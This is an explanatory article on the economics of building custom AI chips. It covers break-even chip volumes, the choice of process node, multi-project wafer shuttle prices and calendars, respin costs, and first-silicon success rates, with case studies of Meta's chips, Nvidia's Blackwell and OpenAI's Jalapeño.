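The model also assumes the buyer uses one chip at a time, but a data centre with plenty of work can replace ten ordinary processors with one custom chip that is ten times as fast. With the same prices, and with both kinds of chip lasting four years and not improving in that time, the simple break-even formula gives about 200,000 chips for a twofold speed-up, 32,000 for tenfold and 3,000 for a hundredfold. A large speed-up therefore takes fewer chips to pay off than in Thompson and Spanuth's table, and a small one takes more.

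The bigger problem for AI is that the paper compares specialised chips, including GPUs, with the central processing unit (CPU) of a PC or server. A company considering its own AI chip today is comparing it with a GPU, which the 8% figure doesn't describe. The $50 manufacturing cost doesn't fit a data-centre AI chip either.

The second point is easy to correct, because the result depends only on the ratio of the fixed cost to the production cost. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and $500 million to develop, every number in the table falls to a sixth of its value. For a twofold speed-up, the company would need about 13,500 chips if GPUs improved by 8% a year, but about 170,000 if they improved by 48%. A designer who misjudges Nvidia's next two generations can therefore misjudge the number of chips needed by a factor of twelve, which is more than the disagreement over IBS's figures.

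Software can raise the threshold further. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting a program for a new chip at $11 a line, or about $1 million for 100,000 lines. That is small compared with the cost of developing an advanced chip if the owner runs a few programs of its own. The cost is much higher for a chip that has to run everybody's existing code. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost around $500 million.

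### Choosing an older node

A company can also reduce the number of chips it needs to repay the fixed cost by lowering that cost, most directly by using an older node. Khazraee and colleagues tested this for four data-centre jobs (mining Bitcoin, mining Litecoin, converting video and running neural networks) on eight nodes from 250nm to 16nm. For each job and node, they searched for the server design with the lowest total cost of ownership, which covers hardware, electricity and the data centre, and then added the fixed cost.

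Under a rule of thumb called the two-for-two rule, a custom chip at least breaks even if the existing computing bill is more than twice the chip's fixed cost and the chip more than halves the cost of each operation. For example, if a company spends $20 million on a job and a chip with a fixed cost of $10 million cuts that bill to $10 million, the saving repays the fixed cost.

Most accelerators in the research literature beat the second condition many times over, so Khazraee and colleagues suggest giving up some of that excess performance for a lower fixed cost by using an older node. This trade makes sense because newer nodes bring smaller gains than they once did. Up to about 90nm, each generation ran at a lower voltage, which saved a lot of energy. After that the voltage hardly fell, while masks and licensed blocks kept getting more expensive. From 250nm to 65nm the computing cost fell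 faster than the fixed cost rose, but beyond 65nm the fixed cost rose faster than the computing cost fell.

The paper's deep-learning chip is an example of this. It needs a 40nm or newer process to respond quickly enough. The table uses the paper's figures to calculate the total cost of a job that would cost $100 million on GPUs.

| Node | Fixed cost | Cost of doing the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
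| 40nm | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | $3.8 million |
| 28nm | $4.3 million | $0.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 16nm | $8.6 million | $0.1 million | $8.7 million |

The 40nm chip already cuts the computing bill by more than 99%, so a newer node can save very little more. Based on Khazraee and colleagues' figures, 28nm becomes the best choice only when the GPU bill passes $326 million, and 16nm only when it passes about $2.9 billion.

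These results all depend on the custom chip's large advantage over the GPU, which is about 400-fold at 28nm. The GPU in the comparison is an Nvidia K20X, which Nvidia did not design mainly for neural networks. If a modern GPU did the same work for a hundredth of the K20X's cost, the 28nm chip would be only about four times better. The 40nm chip would then never be the best choice, and the 16nm chip would become the best choice at a GPU bill of about $29 million instead of $2.9 billion.

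A designer can now hope for an advantage closer to fourfold. When Peng and colleagues compare their design on equal terms with a more recent GPU and a Google TPU, the advantages are 8.3 and 3.7 times. So the paper's general method has held up, but its conclusion that neural-network chips should mostly use old process nodes has not. A company with a very large workload now has good reason to use a leading node, and OpenAI went straight to 3nm with Jalapeño.

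The argument still holds for smaller workloads, especially if the fixed cost is higher than Khazraee and colleagues assumed. Their budget excludes high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and a second attempt if the first chip fails. The workload needed to justify a newer node is proportional to the extra fixed cost, so if moving to that node costs ten times as much, the GPU bill has to be ten times as large.

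A company that starts on an older node can also reuse its design work when it moves to a newer one. When Khazraee and colleagues moved a finished deep-learning design forward by one node, its cost of ownership was only 6% higher than that of a design made for the new node. The move still requires a second layout and mask set.

### A chip for language models

Peng and colleagues extended the *Moonwalk* cost model to 7nm and applied it to large language models. They estimated a fixed cost of about $35 million, covering masks, design tools, licensed blocks, a simple package, server design and labour. That is below the $50–75 million SemiAnalysis gives for start-ups, but fairly close for an estimate that wasn't tested by building a chip.

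The design keeps the whole model in memory on the chips, which is much faster than fetching it from separate memory. Each chip can hold very little of the model, so the work is divided among thousands of small chips. The best version for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, uses 13,056 chips of 140 mm² each.

Building only one such system would be a very poor investment. It would need only about 30 wafers, so each chip's share of the fixed cost would be nearly $2,700, compared with roughly $25 for its silicon. The paper's headline result assumes enough systems to give every Google search a 500-token answer. At the speed Peng and colleagues calculate, this would take about six million chips, and the fixed cost would fall to around $6 per chip.

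At that scale they find a cost per token 97 times lower than on rented A100s, Nvidia's 2020 GPUs. Most of this saving comes from owning the hardware. They estimate that making an A100 instead of renting one cuts the cost 12.7-fold, but concede that this is too high because their model omits liquid cooling and advanced packaging. The 8.3-fold advantage over a GPU built at cost is a better measure of the design. A company deciding what to do next year should compare with the price it would pay for GPUs.

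The break-even test is more convincing because a custom chip needs only a small improvement to pass it. Peng and colleagues take an estimate that ChatGPT cost $255 million a year to run on GPUs in 2023, and calculate that a custom chip would only have to be 1.14 times as cost-effective to repay $35 million. Even at a fixed cost of $100 million, it would have to be about 1.65 times as cost-effective to repay the money within a year.

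If the fixed cost were $500 million instead, no chip could repay it, however good it was, over the 1.5 years that Peng and colleagues assume a server lasts. The whole GPU bill over that time would have been about $380 million. Repaying the fixed cost would require a longer server life or a larger workload, so the $35 million estimate matters a great deal for anyone smaller than the largest AI companies.

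The $35 million estimate is also for an unusually simple chip. Peng and colleagues simulated their system, scaling the memory from a 12nm layout and taking the power figures from the A100. Their design avoids separate high-bandwidth memory and the expensive packages that go with it. Jalapeño appears to use both, so $35 million is probably far too low for a chip like that.

A custom chip also has to stay useful as models change. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, a chip designed for one language model could run other models at 1.1 to 1.5 times the cost per token of chips designed for them. The simulations covered eight models, all from 2023 or earlier and with similar architectures. If the next generation of models needs a different balance of memory and computing, the chip may have to earn back its cost in less time than its owner expected.

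## How prototype shuttles work and what they cost

A company can test part of a design in silicon without buying its own mask set. On a multi-project wafer run, or shuttle, several customers put their designs on one mask set and share the cost. Each customer gets a small batch of dies, usually between 40 and a few hundred, which is enough to test whether a new circuit works.

The practice grew out of university teaching and research. In 1980 the University of Southern California used money from the US defence research agency DARPA to set up MOSIS, a service for designers who could never have paid for a factory run. Its trial run that August combined 65 projects from eight organisations. Designers sent their files over ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and within a few years were getting chips back about a month after a run closed. Companies later used the service too. *Share and share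 alike*, an article by MOSIS in Tech Design Forum, reports that almost half of its business then came from firms with 500 or more staff. TSMC began its own service in 1998 and now offers up to ten shuttles a month, on processes from 0.5 μm down to 2nm, according to TSMC's *CyberShuttle*.

### Sharing the masks and cutting the wafer

The customer first picks a process and books a place on a run, either with the foundry or through a broker that collects designs from many small customers. The broker checks that the design file is readable, that the layers have the right names, and that the area and number of connection pads match the booking. Tech Design Forum warns customers not to confuse these checks with the full check against the foundry's layout rules. The broker passes the file to the foundry, which arranges all the designs within one exposure field and makes a single mask set from them.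 The printing machine repeats that field across the wafer, so every exposure prints at least one copy of each customer's design.

The diamond blade that cuts the wafer into dies has to run all the way across it. If a short die sits next to a tall one, a cut along the edge of the short die goes through the tall one. The layout of the field therefore determines how many dies come out intact.

*Reticle Floorplanning with Guaranteed Yield for Multi-Project Wafers* (Kahng and Reda, 2004) estimates this loss by simulating ten groups of 9 to 20 designs on a wafer with room for 100 exposures. Saving all 100 copies of every design requires each row of the layout to contain only dies of the same height and each column only dies of the same width. These layouts took up twice the combined area of the designs. If customers could accept 50 copies of each design, the layout needed only a third more area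 than the designs themselves, and with 30 copies about a fifth more.

A foundry can recover some of the loss by cutting different wafers along different lines, so that one wafer supplies the dies lost from another. It can also saw a wafer into halves or quarters and cut each piece differently. In *Yield-Driven Multi-Project Reticle Design and Wafer Dicing*, Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues needed 42% fewer wafers on industry test cases with the first method alone, and 63% fewer when they also quartered the wafers.

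The customer usually receives loose dies. Muse Semiconductor, an American broker for TSMC's shuttles, delivers 100 dies from a process that uses 300 mm wafers and 40 from one that uses 200 mm wafers. GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program* includes up to 100 in the basic fee. More are available, but Muse's customers have to order them within six months of the first delivery, and after tape-out the smallest extra order is three times the standard quantity. Muse also supplies whole wafers, but only after having other customers' designs removed, which leaves the wafer fit only for electrical probing.

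### Dedicated runs and multi-layer masks

On a dedicated run, the masks and wafers carry one customer's design. The customer pays for all the masks, chooses the date and can order as many wafers as the foundry will make. A cheaper kind of dedicated run uses multi-layer masks.

A multi-layer mask holds several layers of the same design on one plate, usually four, with one in each quarter. To print a layer, the machine exposes its quarter and covers the other three. A design with 40 layers needs 10 plates instead of 40. Europractice's *Volume Production* puts the saving on masks at about 60%. This is presumably less than the 75% cut in plates because someone still has to prepare the data for every layer, and the whole plate has to meet the requirements of its most demanding layer.

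| | Shuttle | Multi-layer mask | Full mask set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose designs are on the plate | Several customers' | One customer's | One customer's |
| Layers on each plate | One | Usually four | One |
| Date | Fixed calendar | Customer's choice | Customer's choice |
| Delivery | Tens to a few hundred dies | A few wafers, or a few hundred dies | As many wafers as ordered |
| Use in production | Rarely | Low volumes, under conditions | Yes |

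The drawback is slower printing. Each exposure covers only a quarter of the usual area, so the machine has to make about four times as many. AnySilicon, a trade marketplace for chip services, says this raises the wafer price. It advises customers to ask whether their foundry supports the method, because foundries dislike losing throughput. Europractice can arrange it at GlobalFoundries and three other manufacturers, but not at TSMC.

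A four-layer mask also limits die size, because each layer gets only a quarter of the field. The die can measure at most 13 by 16.5 mm, or about 214 mm². That is plenty for an edge chip but too small for a data-centre accelerator the size of Jalapeño.

### Prices per square millimetre

Most foundries quote shuttle prices privately, but Europractice, a European service that books shuttle space mainly for universities, research institutes and small companies, publishes a price list for 2026. The standard prices below exclude its academic discount, which is about 9% at GlobalFoundries.

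| Process | Standard price | Smallest possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 28nm | €12,430 per mm² | €49,720 (4 mm²) |
| GlobalFoundries 22nm | €17,820 per mm² | €71,280 (4 mm²) |
| GlobalFoundries 12nm | €27,500 per mm² | €110,000 (4 mm²) |
| TSMC 16nm, small blocks | €30,592 for the first mm², then about €2,827 per 0.1 mm² | €30,592 (1 mm²) |

The TSMC price is for mini@sic, a scheme for academic work. According to Europractice's *MPW Fabrication*, a foundry's minimum block is often larger than a teaching or research design needs, so Europractice buys a standard block and resells it in pieces. Each mm² costs more this way, but the total can be much lower. At GlobalFoundries 12nm, a small block costs €36,300 per mm², so a university with a 1 mm² design pays €36,300 instead of €110,000 for the ordinary run. Above about 3 mm², the ordinary run is cheaper.

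Selected universities can also use TSMC's 7nm process. Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program* lists a special price of €49,050 for the first 2 mm² and €2,384 for each further 0.1 mm². TSMC reviews every application. No comparable price for companies is public.

A 25 mm² test chip at GlobalFoundries 12nm costs €687,500. If it comes with 100 dies, each die costs €6,875, while the same silicon would cost a few dollars on a production wafer.

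The savings that sellers advertise apply to small designs. Europractice says sharing cuts the cost of a full prototype run to 10% or even 5%, and TSMC advertises savings of up to 90%. Baas quotes a 2016 figure from AMD's Mark Papermaster of $4 million for a 14/16nm mask set. If one euro is counted as one dollar, 5 to 10% of that amount buys only 7 to 15 mm² at the 12nm price, and the 25 mm² chip costs 17% as much as the mask set.

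### When sharing stops paying

The shuttle bill rises with the area of the design, while a mask set costs roughly the same for a small die as for a large one. The two are equal when

area = mask-set cost ÷ shuttle price per mm²

With a $4 million mask set and €27,500 per mm², again treating the currencies as equal, this gives about 145 mm².

| Design at 12nm | Shuttle bill | Share of a $4 million mask set |
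|---|---|---|
| 25 mm² test chip | €687,500 | 17% |
| 50 mm² edge chip | €1.4 million | 34% |
| 145 mm² | €4 million | 100% |
| 800 mm² accelerator | €22 million | 550% |

The 800 mm² case is hypothetical, since a die that size leaves no room for other customers' designs. On several of GlobalFoundries' older processes, the Europractice list limits dies to 11 mm per side, or 121 mm².

The 145 mm² figure is also rough, mainly because the mask price dates from 2016 and is for a slightly different process. If a mask set now costs $2 million, the crossover falls to 73 mm². At the $5.7 million that Khazraee and colleagues assumed for 16nm, it rises to 207 mm². The calculation leaves out the wafers for the dedicated run, but 25 of them at $10,000 each would only move the crossover from 145 to about 155 mm².

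Multi-layer masks would become cheaper than a shuttle at a much smaller chip size than a full mask set does. A 60% saving would cut the $4 million set to $1.6 million, which is what a shuttle costs for a 58 mm² chip. If GlobalFoundries offers multi-layer masks at 12nm, they would be the cheapest way to prototype chips between 58 mm² and the 214 mm² limit.

For a company that intends to sell or deploy its chip, however, the shuttle is an extra expense, since the company will still need its own mask set afterwards. Counting only masks, spending €687,500 on a test chip makes sense if it lowers the chance of having to remake a whole $4 million set by more than 17 percentage points. A failed full-size chip also wastes months, which strengthens the case for a test chip, but the test chip takes months of its own.

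### The calendar

Shuttles run to a timetable. These are the dates for three of TSMC's 2026 runs in Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026).

| Step | 7nm, April | 16nm, April | 28nm, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve by | 23 December 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 26 January |
| Sign the order by | 6 February | 6 February | 6 March |
| Trial submission | 11 March | 11 March | 8 April |
| Final design file | 5 April | 5 April | 3 May |
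| Tape-out | 7 April | 7 April | 5 May |
| Estimated shipment | 6 August | 4 July | 26 July |
| Days from tape-out to shipment | 121 | 88 | 82 |

A 7nm customer had to reserve a place on the shuttle 226 days before the estimated shipment date, with more than three months of design time left. The dates apply to orders of fewer than 200 dies, and Europractice warns that even these may take another one to three weeks to arrive. Packaging and testing come after that.

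Europractice wants the final file two weeks sooner if the foundry has to insert blocks licensed from other firms into the layout. This affects AI chips in particular, since most of them use licensed memory controllers and interfaces. TSMC asks for a new submission even over a small typing error or a missing file, and the customer can lose its place if a mistake is found at this stage.

Of the TSMC processes at 28nm and below that Europractice lists, the newest has the fewest shuttle runs, with two at 7nm in 2026, compared with six at 16nm and eight at 28nm. Samsung plans 18 runs in 2027, including seven at 2nm and 4nm, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans MPW Expansion to 2nm in 2027* (2026). The 2nm runs will be Samsung's first at that node, which TSMC added to its shuttles in 2025.

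### What it costs to miss a run

At 16nm, TSMC's 2026 runs are eight to ten weeks apart, but a team that misses one can be delayed by twice that long. Suppose a team discovers in late March that its design won't be ready for the April tape-out. The deadline to reserve a place in the June run passed on 25 February, and the team couldn't have booked one as a precaution because Europractice doesn't accept backup reservations. Unless the June run still has room, the next tape-out is on 10 August, 125 days after the one the team missed.

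Designers who book late may struggle to find a place on a shuttle. Europractice describes several TSMC shuttles as "extremely loaded" and keeps waiting lists when necessary. Users of small blocks have even fewer options, because the mini@sic edition of Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists only two 16nm tape-outs, on 7 April and 30 November, nearly eight months apart.

Waiting can cost more than the silicon. At the $13,000 a month for pay and benefits that Khazraee and colleagues' figures imply, a team of 30 engineers costs $390,000 a month, or about $1.6 million over four months, more than twice the price of the 25 mm² test chip. The engineers can spend some of that time on software or the next version, but the product still comes out four months later. For the newest processes, TrendForce's *IC Design Leaders Scramble for 2nm Advantage as TSMC Launches September CyberShuttle*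 (2024) reports that companies missing the first 2nm shuttle could fall up to six months behind competitors.

Some delays are outside a team's control. GlobalFoundries sends a shuttle only once enough customers have signed up, and Europractice's calendar records a 65nm run cancelled in January 2026. A team that finishes early also has to wait for the common date. The cost model by Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues charges each project a fixed amount for every day it waits for the last design on its mask set. Their method starts with a separate mask set for every project and merges neighbouring sets as long as the saving on masks exceeds the cost of waiting. Under that rule, a project with expensive delays may be better off paying for its own masks even when its die is small.

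### What a small test chip can prove

An AI accelerator repeats the same arithmetic unit many times, so it suits a small test chip. A 25 mm² die can hold a few of these units and some memory, and engineers can check the units' results and measure their speed and energy use per operation. They can also test an interface to other chips. TSMC lists sub-circuits, cell libraries and input-output circuits among the things its shuttles validate. For an extra charge, Muse supplies wafers deliberately made at the edges of the process's normal range, so customers can check whether a circuit still works with unusually fast or slow transistors.

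AnySilicon recommends 28nm shuttles for confirming an architecture and getting controlled first silicon, and advises against using them for designs that are still changing. Research groups do use the node for newer ideas. For example, NW AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR Shuttle* invites proposals for a shared TSMC 28nm run for AI and other emerging hardware, with places awarded competitively.

Power is harder to predict from a small die. Jalapeño's compute die is about 34 times the size of a 25 mm² test chip. Engineers can scale up the energy per operation, but they can't use the test chip to measure how far the voltage drops when every unit on the large die switches at once, or where the heat collects.

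A hundred small dies also provide very little information about yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose defects fall at random and half of all 815 mm² dies are flawless. Then about 98 of 100 dies measuring 25 mm² would be flawless. If the defect rate were twice as high, only a quarter of the large dies would be flawless, but about 96 of the small ones still would be. The difference between two and four bad dies in one delivery is too small to distinguish the two defect rates reliably, yet the higher rate would double the cost of each flawless accelerator.

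A test chip also does not establish whether the memory and packaging will work. It can include the circuit that communicates with high-bandwidth memory, and a company can pay to package the chip with a memory stack, but that package would be far less complex than Jalapeño's. Designers need the full chip to test how a whole system behaves when thousands of chips exchange data under real software.

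### Why the masks can't go into production

If the test chip works, the customer can't simply order more wafers from the same masks, because those masks also carry other companies' designs and every exposure would print all of them.

Producing chips on shared wafers is also expensive. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 full exposures, so a 25 mm² design that appears once in each exposure yields at most about 60 dies per wafer. With its own masks, the same design would yield about 2,700. At $10,000 for a 7nm wafer, each die would cost about $167 on a shared wafer, compared with $3.70 on a dedicated one. The savings would cover a $10.5 million mask set after about 64,000 chips, or sooner if sawing the shared wafers destroyed some of the dies.

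Below that volume, sharing can make sense for actual products if the foundry and the other customers agree. MOSIS accepted orders of up to several thousand dies and suggested using them for a first production run. *Reticle Design for Minimizing Multiproject Wafer Production Cost* also finds shared masks useful for low to medium volumes, partly because they can bring a product to market earlier. Sharing could suit a specialised edge chip but is unlikely to suit a data-centre accelerator.

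More often, the shuttle dies help to justify buying a dedicated mask set. Electronic Design's *Share and Share Alike Among Wafers* points out that a chip company can get its customers to approve shuttle samples before it commits to that purchase. The engineers then lay out the full chip around the circuits they have tested. Most of the full chip has still never been made in silicon, and the foundry makes new masks for every layer.

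## Tape-outs, respins and the length of a design cycle

Most full-size chips go through the factory more than once before they go on sale. Extra engineers do little to speed this up, because the foundry has to print the layers one after another.

### From first silicon to a decision

When the first packaged chips arrive, engineers begin by checking that each chip draws a sensible amount of current, that its clocks run and that it can load its firmware. Then they test the memory and the links to other chips, and finally run real AI models.

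A fault is much harder to trace in silicon than in simulation, where an engineer can look at any signal in the design. Engineers can't directly probe almost all the wires in a finished chip. Designers therefore add test circuits that can freeze the chip and read out its internal state, which engineers compare with the simulation. The first version of OpenAI's Jalapeño had limited tools for recording what the chip was doing, and Shan and colleagues say the tools on the second version are much better.

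Engineers can sometimes test a repair before paying for new masks by using a focused ion beam to cut a wire or deposit a new one on a single die. This is slow and only works for small changes, but it can confirm that the team has found the cause of the fault.

The team then has to decide when to order the corrected masks. Ordering at once saves weeks, but one fault can hide others. For example, if the memory link is broken, nobody can properly test the circuits that depend on it. Waiting lets the team fix more faults with a single set of corrected masks.

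### Full respins and metal-only changes

Engineers call each version of a chip a stepping and name it with a letter and a number. By a common convention, the number changes if only the wiring is new (A0 to A1) and the letter changes if the transistor layers are new too (A0 to B0), though some companies use the names more loosely.

A B0 is therefore usually a full respin, with a whole new mask set. An A1 is a metal-only change, which keeps the transistors where they are and connects them differently. This can add logic as well as remove it, because designers scatter spare gates across the chip. It can't make a memory bigger or add a new block.

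The table compares the two for a 3nm AI chip with 19 wiring layers, using the mask prices and processing times given earlier. Replacing all the wiring takes about 38 masks, at two per layer.

| | Full respin | Metal-only change |
|---|---|---|
| Masks replaced | All 60–100 | 3 for a small fix, about 38 for all the wiring |
| Cost of masks | $20–30 million | $0.9–1.5 million for 3 EUV masks, perhaps $7–9 million for all 38 |
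| Wafer processing | 3–4 months | About 2 months, if part-finished wafers are waiting |
| What it can repair | Almost anything in the design | Faults that new wiring and spare gates can fix |

The $7–9 million estimate assumes that ten of the 38 masks are EUV masks and that the other 28 cost $150,000 each. At the same unit prices, a full set costs $12–22 million, so a respin that replaces all the wiring masks saves only about half the cost of a full set.

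The time saving depends on the foundry holding back some wafers from the first run once their transistors are finished, so that they need only the wiring. At Jones's estimate of a day and a half per exposure, 38 exposures take 57 days. A fix in the lowest wiring layer takes nearly all of that time even if it changes only one mask, because the foundry still has to print every layer above it.

Metal-only changes save a smaller share of the cost and time at advanced nodes than at older ones. On older chips, the finest and most expensive masks were mostly for the transistors, which a wiring fix leaves alone. At 3nm, the lowest wiring layers also need EUV masks, and some may need two each. Three EUV masks cost about as much as an entire 28nm set. The wiring is also more crowded, so a new connection may have to detour through several layers. Building the wiring for an AI chip with 19 wiring layers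 takes about twice as long as for a cheap mobile chip with 10. In dollars, though, a small metal fix saves far more at 3nm than it could at 28nm, where the whole mask set costs only $1 million to $2 million.

### How often the first version goes into production

The newest figures come from Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey run with the Wilson Research Group. Of its 604 participants, 320 worked on chips that need their own masks and 284 on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Only 5% of the first group reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to a Siemens blog post by Harry Foster, who runs the study. If all 320 answered the question, that is 16 people.

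The 95% of first chips counted as misses can include chips that work. Siemens (2016) measures the number of spins a project needs before production, so a working chip that gets a second version before it goes on sale counts as a miss. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. According to the same article, companies making chips for their own use often budget for a respin. Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan is less tolerant of respins, judging by the title of Nenni (2026), *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*.

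The long-term trend is less certain than the headline. The success rate was a little over 30% in 2016 and, according to SemiWiki, 24% in 2022. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing those years directly with later ones, because in 2024 the company stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a firm that supplies screened participants. However, Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, published with the 2024 results, says that year's participants still came from industry lists. If so, the recruitment method changed between 2024 and 2026, the same period in which the success rate fell by almost two thirds.

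The drop is too large to be chance, but the mix of participants could explain part of it. Siemens notes that participation in 2026 was particularly strong among people working on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. So the 5% is weak evidence that the whole industry has got worse, but it may be a fair guide for a company planning an AI chip. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

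Logic errors are still a major cause of respins. In 2022 they ranked first, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that by 2024 the share of logic errors was stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were growing. Participants in the 2026 survey also named firmware and timing. One respin can have several causes, so the percentages in these surveys add up to more than 100.

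Many logic errors start before anyone writes code. Schirrmeister says the 2024 survey traced 70% of respins to design errors from changes in the specification. The engineers may have built what the document described after the plan had changed, or someone may have misread the document.

Heavier workloads are another likely reason for the decline in first-silicon success. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies which used to design one chip every 18 months now design four or five a year, without hiring to match. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds the decline especially pronounced among carmakers, consumer brands and cloud companies that used to buy their chips.

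### The expected number of attempts

A simple model shows what these failures do to a budget. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The expected number of attempts is

1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1 ÷ p

If an attempt costs $30 million and takes six months, and *p* is 0.5, the company should expect to need two attempts on average, which would cost $60 million and take a year. Half of such projects would finish after one attempt, but one in eight would need at least four, which would cost $120 million or more and take at least two years.

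The model breaks down if *p* is the survey's 5%. It then predicts 20 attempts, $600 million and ten years, and no company works like that. A second attempt starts with a chip that mostly works and a list of known faults, so its chance of success is much higher. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₁ and each later one with *p*₂, the formula becomes

expected attempts = 1 + (1 − p₁) ÷ p₂

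With *p*₁ at 5% and *p*₂ at 50%, that gives 2.9 attempts. If *p*₁ were 30%, as it was in 2016, it would be 2.4. On these assumptions, the fall in first-silicon success adds half an attempt to a project, or $15 million and three months.

Later attempts may also be cheaper. If every respin in the 5% case were a metal-only change costing $5 million and taking four months, the whole project would cost about $40 million and take nearly 14 months. That is less than half the cost of 2.9 full attempts, but it saves only about a fifth of the time.

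Attempts can also be linked in a way that raises the average number needed. If half of all teams have an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 20% chance, the average chance on the first attempt is 50%. But a team that has just failed is probably one of the weaker ones, so its chance on the second attempt is only 32%. The average number of attempts needed is 3.1, compared with 2 if every team had a 50% chance each time. A first failure should therefore make an investor more cautious about the next attempt, unless the team can show exactly what went wrong.

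### When months cost more than masks

Nvidia's correction of Blackwell, its GPU generation announced in 2024, shows how little the masks can matter to a large seller. That August, the company said it had changed the GPU's mask to improve production yield, according to Fortune (2024). Fierce Sensors reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts the change was complete and had needed no functional changes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* quotes him later calling the problem a design flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault. The design produced working chips, but too few per wafer. Nvidia's statements don't show how many masks it replaced, though a fix with no functional changes could have been metal-only.

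CRN's *Nvidia* cites early reports of a delay of three months or more, including one that the first Blackwell GPU would arrive in the fourth quarter instead of the third. Nvidia said the fourth quarter was in line with its earlier plans.

NVIDIA (2024) reported data-centre revenue of $26.3 billion for the quarter ending in July 2024. At that rate, about two and a half hours of revenue would cover a $30 million mask set. The company did not lose three months of revenue, because it could keep selling its previous generation, Hopper, which was in strong demand. But losing even 1% of one quarter's data-centre revenue would have cost it $263 million, the price of almost nine such mask sets.

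When a respin delays a chip, a company that makes it for its own use loses savings instead of sales. Suppose the company installs 100,000 chips that save $5,000 each over three years, after which newer GPUs overtake them. A six-month delay removes a sixth of the savings, or $83 million. With 7,000 chips, the same delay costs less than $6 million, much less than a new 3nm mask set. On these assumptions, the lost savings exceed the cost of a $30 million mask set above about 36,000 chips. This calculation leaves out the risk that a start-up runs out of money during the extra six months.

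### Meta's test chips

A chip that passes its laboratory tests can still fail as a product. Meta gave up on an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale deployment and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022, according to the Reuters story in the Taipei Times. By then Meta had paid for the chip's design, masks and first wafers.

By March 2025 Meta had taped out its first training chip and was testing it in another small deployment. If the chip failed, Meta would have to diagnose the problem and repeat the tape-out, which usually costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months. Meta's chief product officer called a later inference chip, used to recommend content, a big success.

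Testing of a newer chip, code-named Iris, took only six weeks and found no major issues, according to an internal memo described in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*, by Paul, Cherney and Nellis. Meta had begun its chip effort more than five years earlier. It now plans to launch a chip about every six months through 2027. Getting from tape-out to working silicon can take about six months, so Meta will probably have to commit to some designs before it has finished testing the previous ones, and a fault in one chip could then reappear in the next.

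### Raising the odds before tape-out

In the simple model, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the expected number of attempts from 2 to 1.67, which saves $10 million and two months. Even a modest improvement therefore justifies spending several million dollars on better verification. Verification already takes an average of 49% of project time, according to Siemens.

The speed of simulators and emulators limits how much engineers can check before a chip is made. A chip like Jalapeño, running at 1.7 GHz, completes a trillion clock cycles in about ten minutes. An emulator at 50 MHz takes five and a half hours to run the same number, and ordinary simulation, about a thousand times slower, would take more than seven months. Simulation is therefore best for testing individual blocks in detail, while emulators can start an operating system or run part of an AI model. Siemens (2026) announced that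 Nvidia had captured trillions of cycles in days, before first silicon, on a system built from FPGAs. The finished chip would run that many in an hour or so.

Clarke reports fewer respins in projects that use advanced methods such as formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof. However, these projects may also have better teams.

None of these methods catches everything. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes designs in which every block is correct and the software starts on the emulator, but the finished product fails because of how the parts interact under real conditions. Two teams may have made different but reasonable assumptions about power or error recovery. An emulator also imitates only the chip's logic, so it can't show low yield or a drop in voltage. More emulation probably wouldn't have caught Blackwell's flaw, because the logic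 was fine.

### Jalapeño from first hire to deployment

The schedule for OpenAI's chip is unusually well documented. The table combines dates from OpenAI and from Shan and colleagues. The dates for the start of design and the arrival of first silicon are calculated from the intervals these sources give.

| Date | Event | Months from tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first team | −16 |
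| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, by OpenAI's count | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First silicon reaches the laboratory | 6 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI unveils the chip, with samples already running models | 7 |
| August 2026 | B0 is in the factory | 9 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | 13 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the scheduled output | About 25 |

The nine months end at tape-out, as the text of OpenAI's announcement makes clear, although its summary line describes them as "from design to production". Their start date is also somewhat uncertain. In March 2025, Silicon UK's *Meta Tests First In-house Chip To Train AI Systems* mentioned reports from the previous month that OpenAI was finalising its first chip and would send it to TSMC within a few months. By OpenAI's count, Jalapeño's design had only just begun. Either those reports were premature,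 or OpenAI reworked an earlier design and counted the nine months from the rework. The 16 months are a safer guide for anyone planning a similar project.

The first chips arrived about six months after tape-out, a period that included making the masks and assembling the complex package as well as processing the wafers. By late August, the A0 chip was running at 1.70 GHz, with 1.80 GHz planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). It also did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost all the tests that Shan and colleagues describe, though OpenAI supplied the numbers and they checked only some of the runs in person.

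OpenAI still made a second version, B0, which delivers about 25% more performance per watt than A0. If B0 goes into production instead of A0, Jalapeño will count as a first-silicon failure in Siemens' survey, even though A0 is an impressive first chip.

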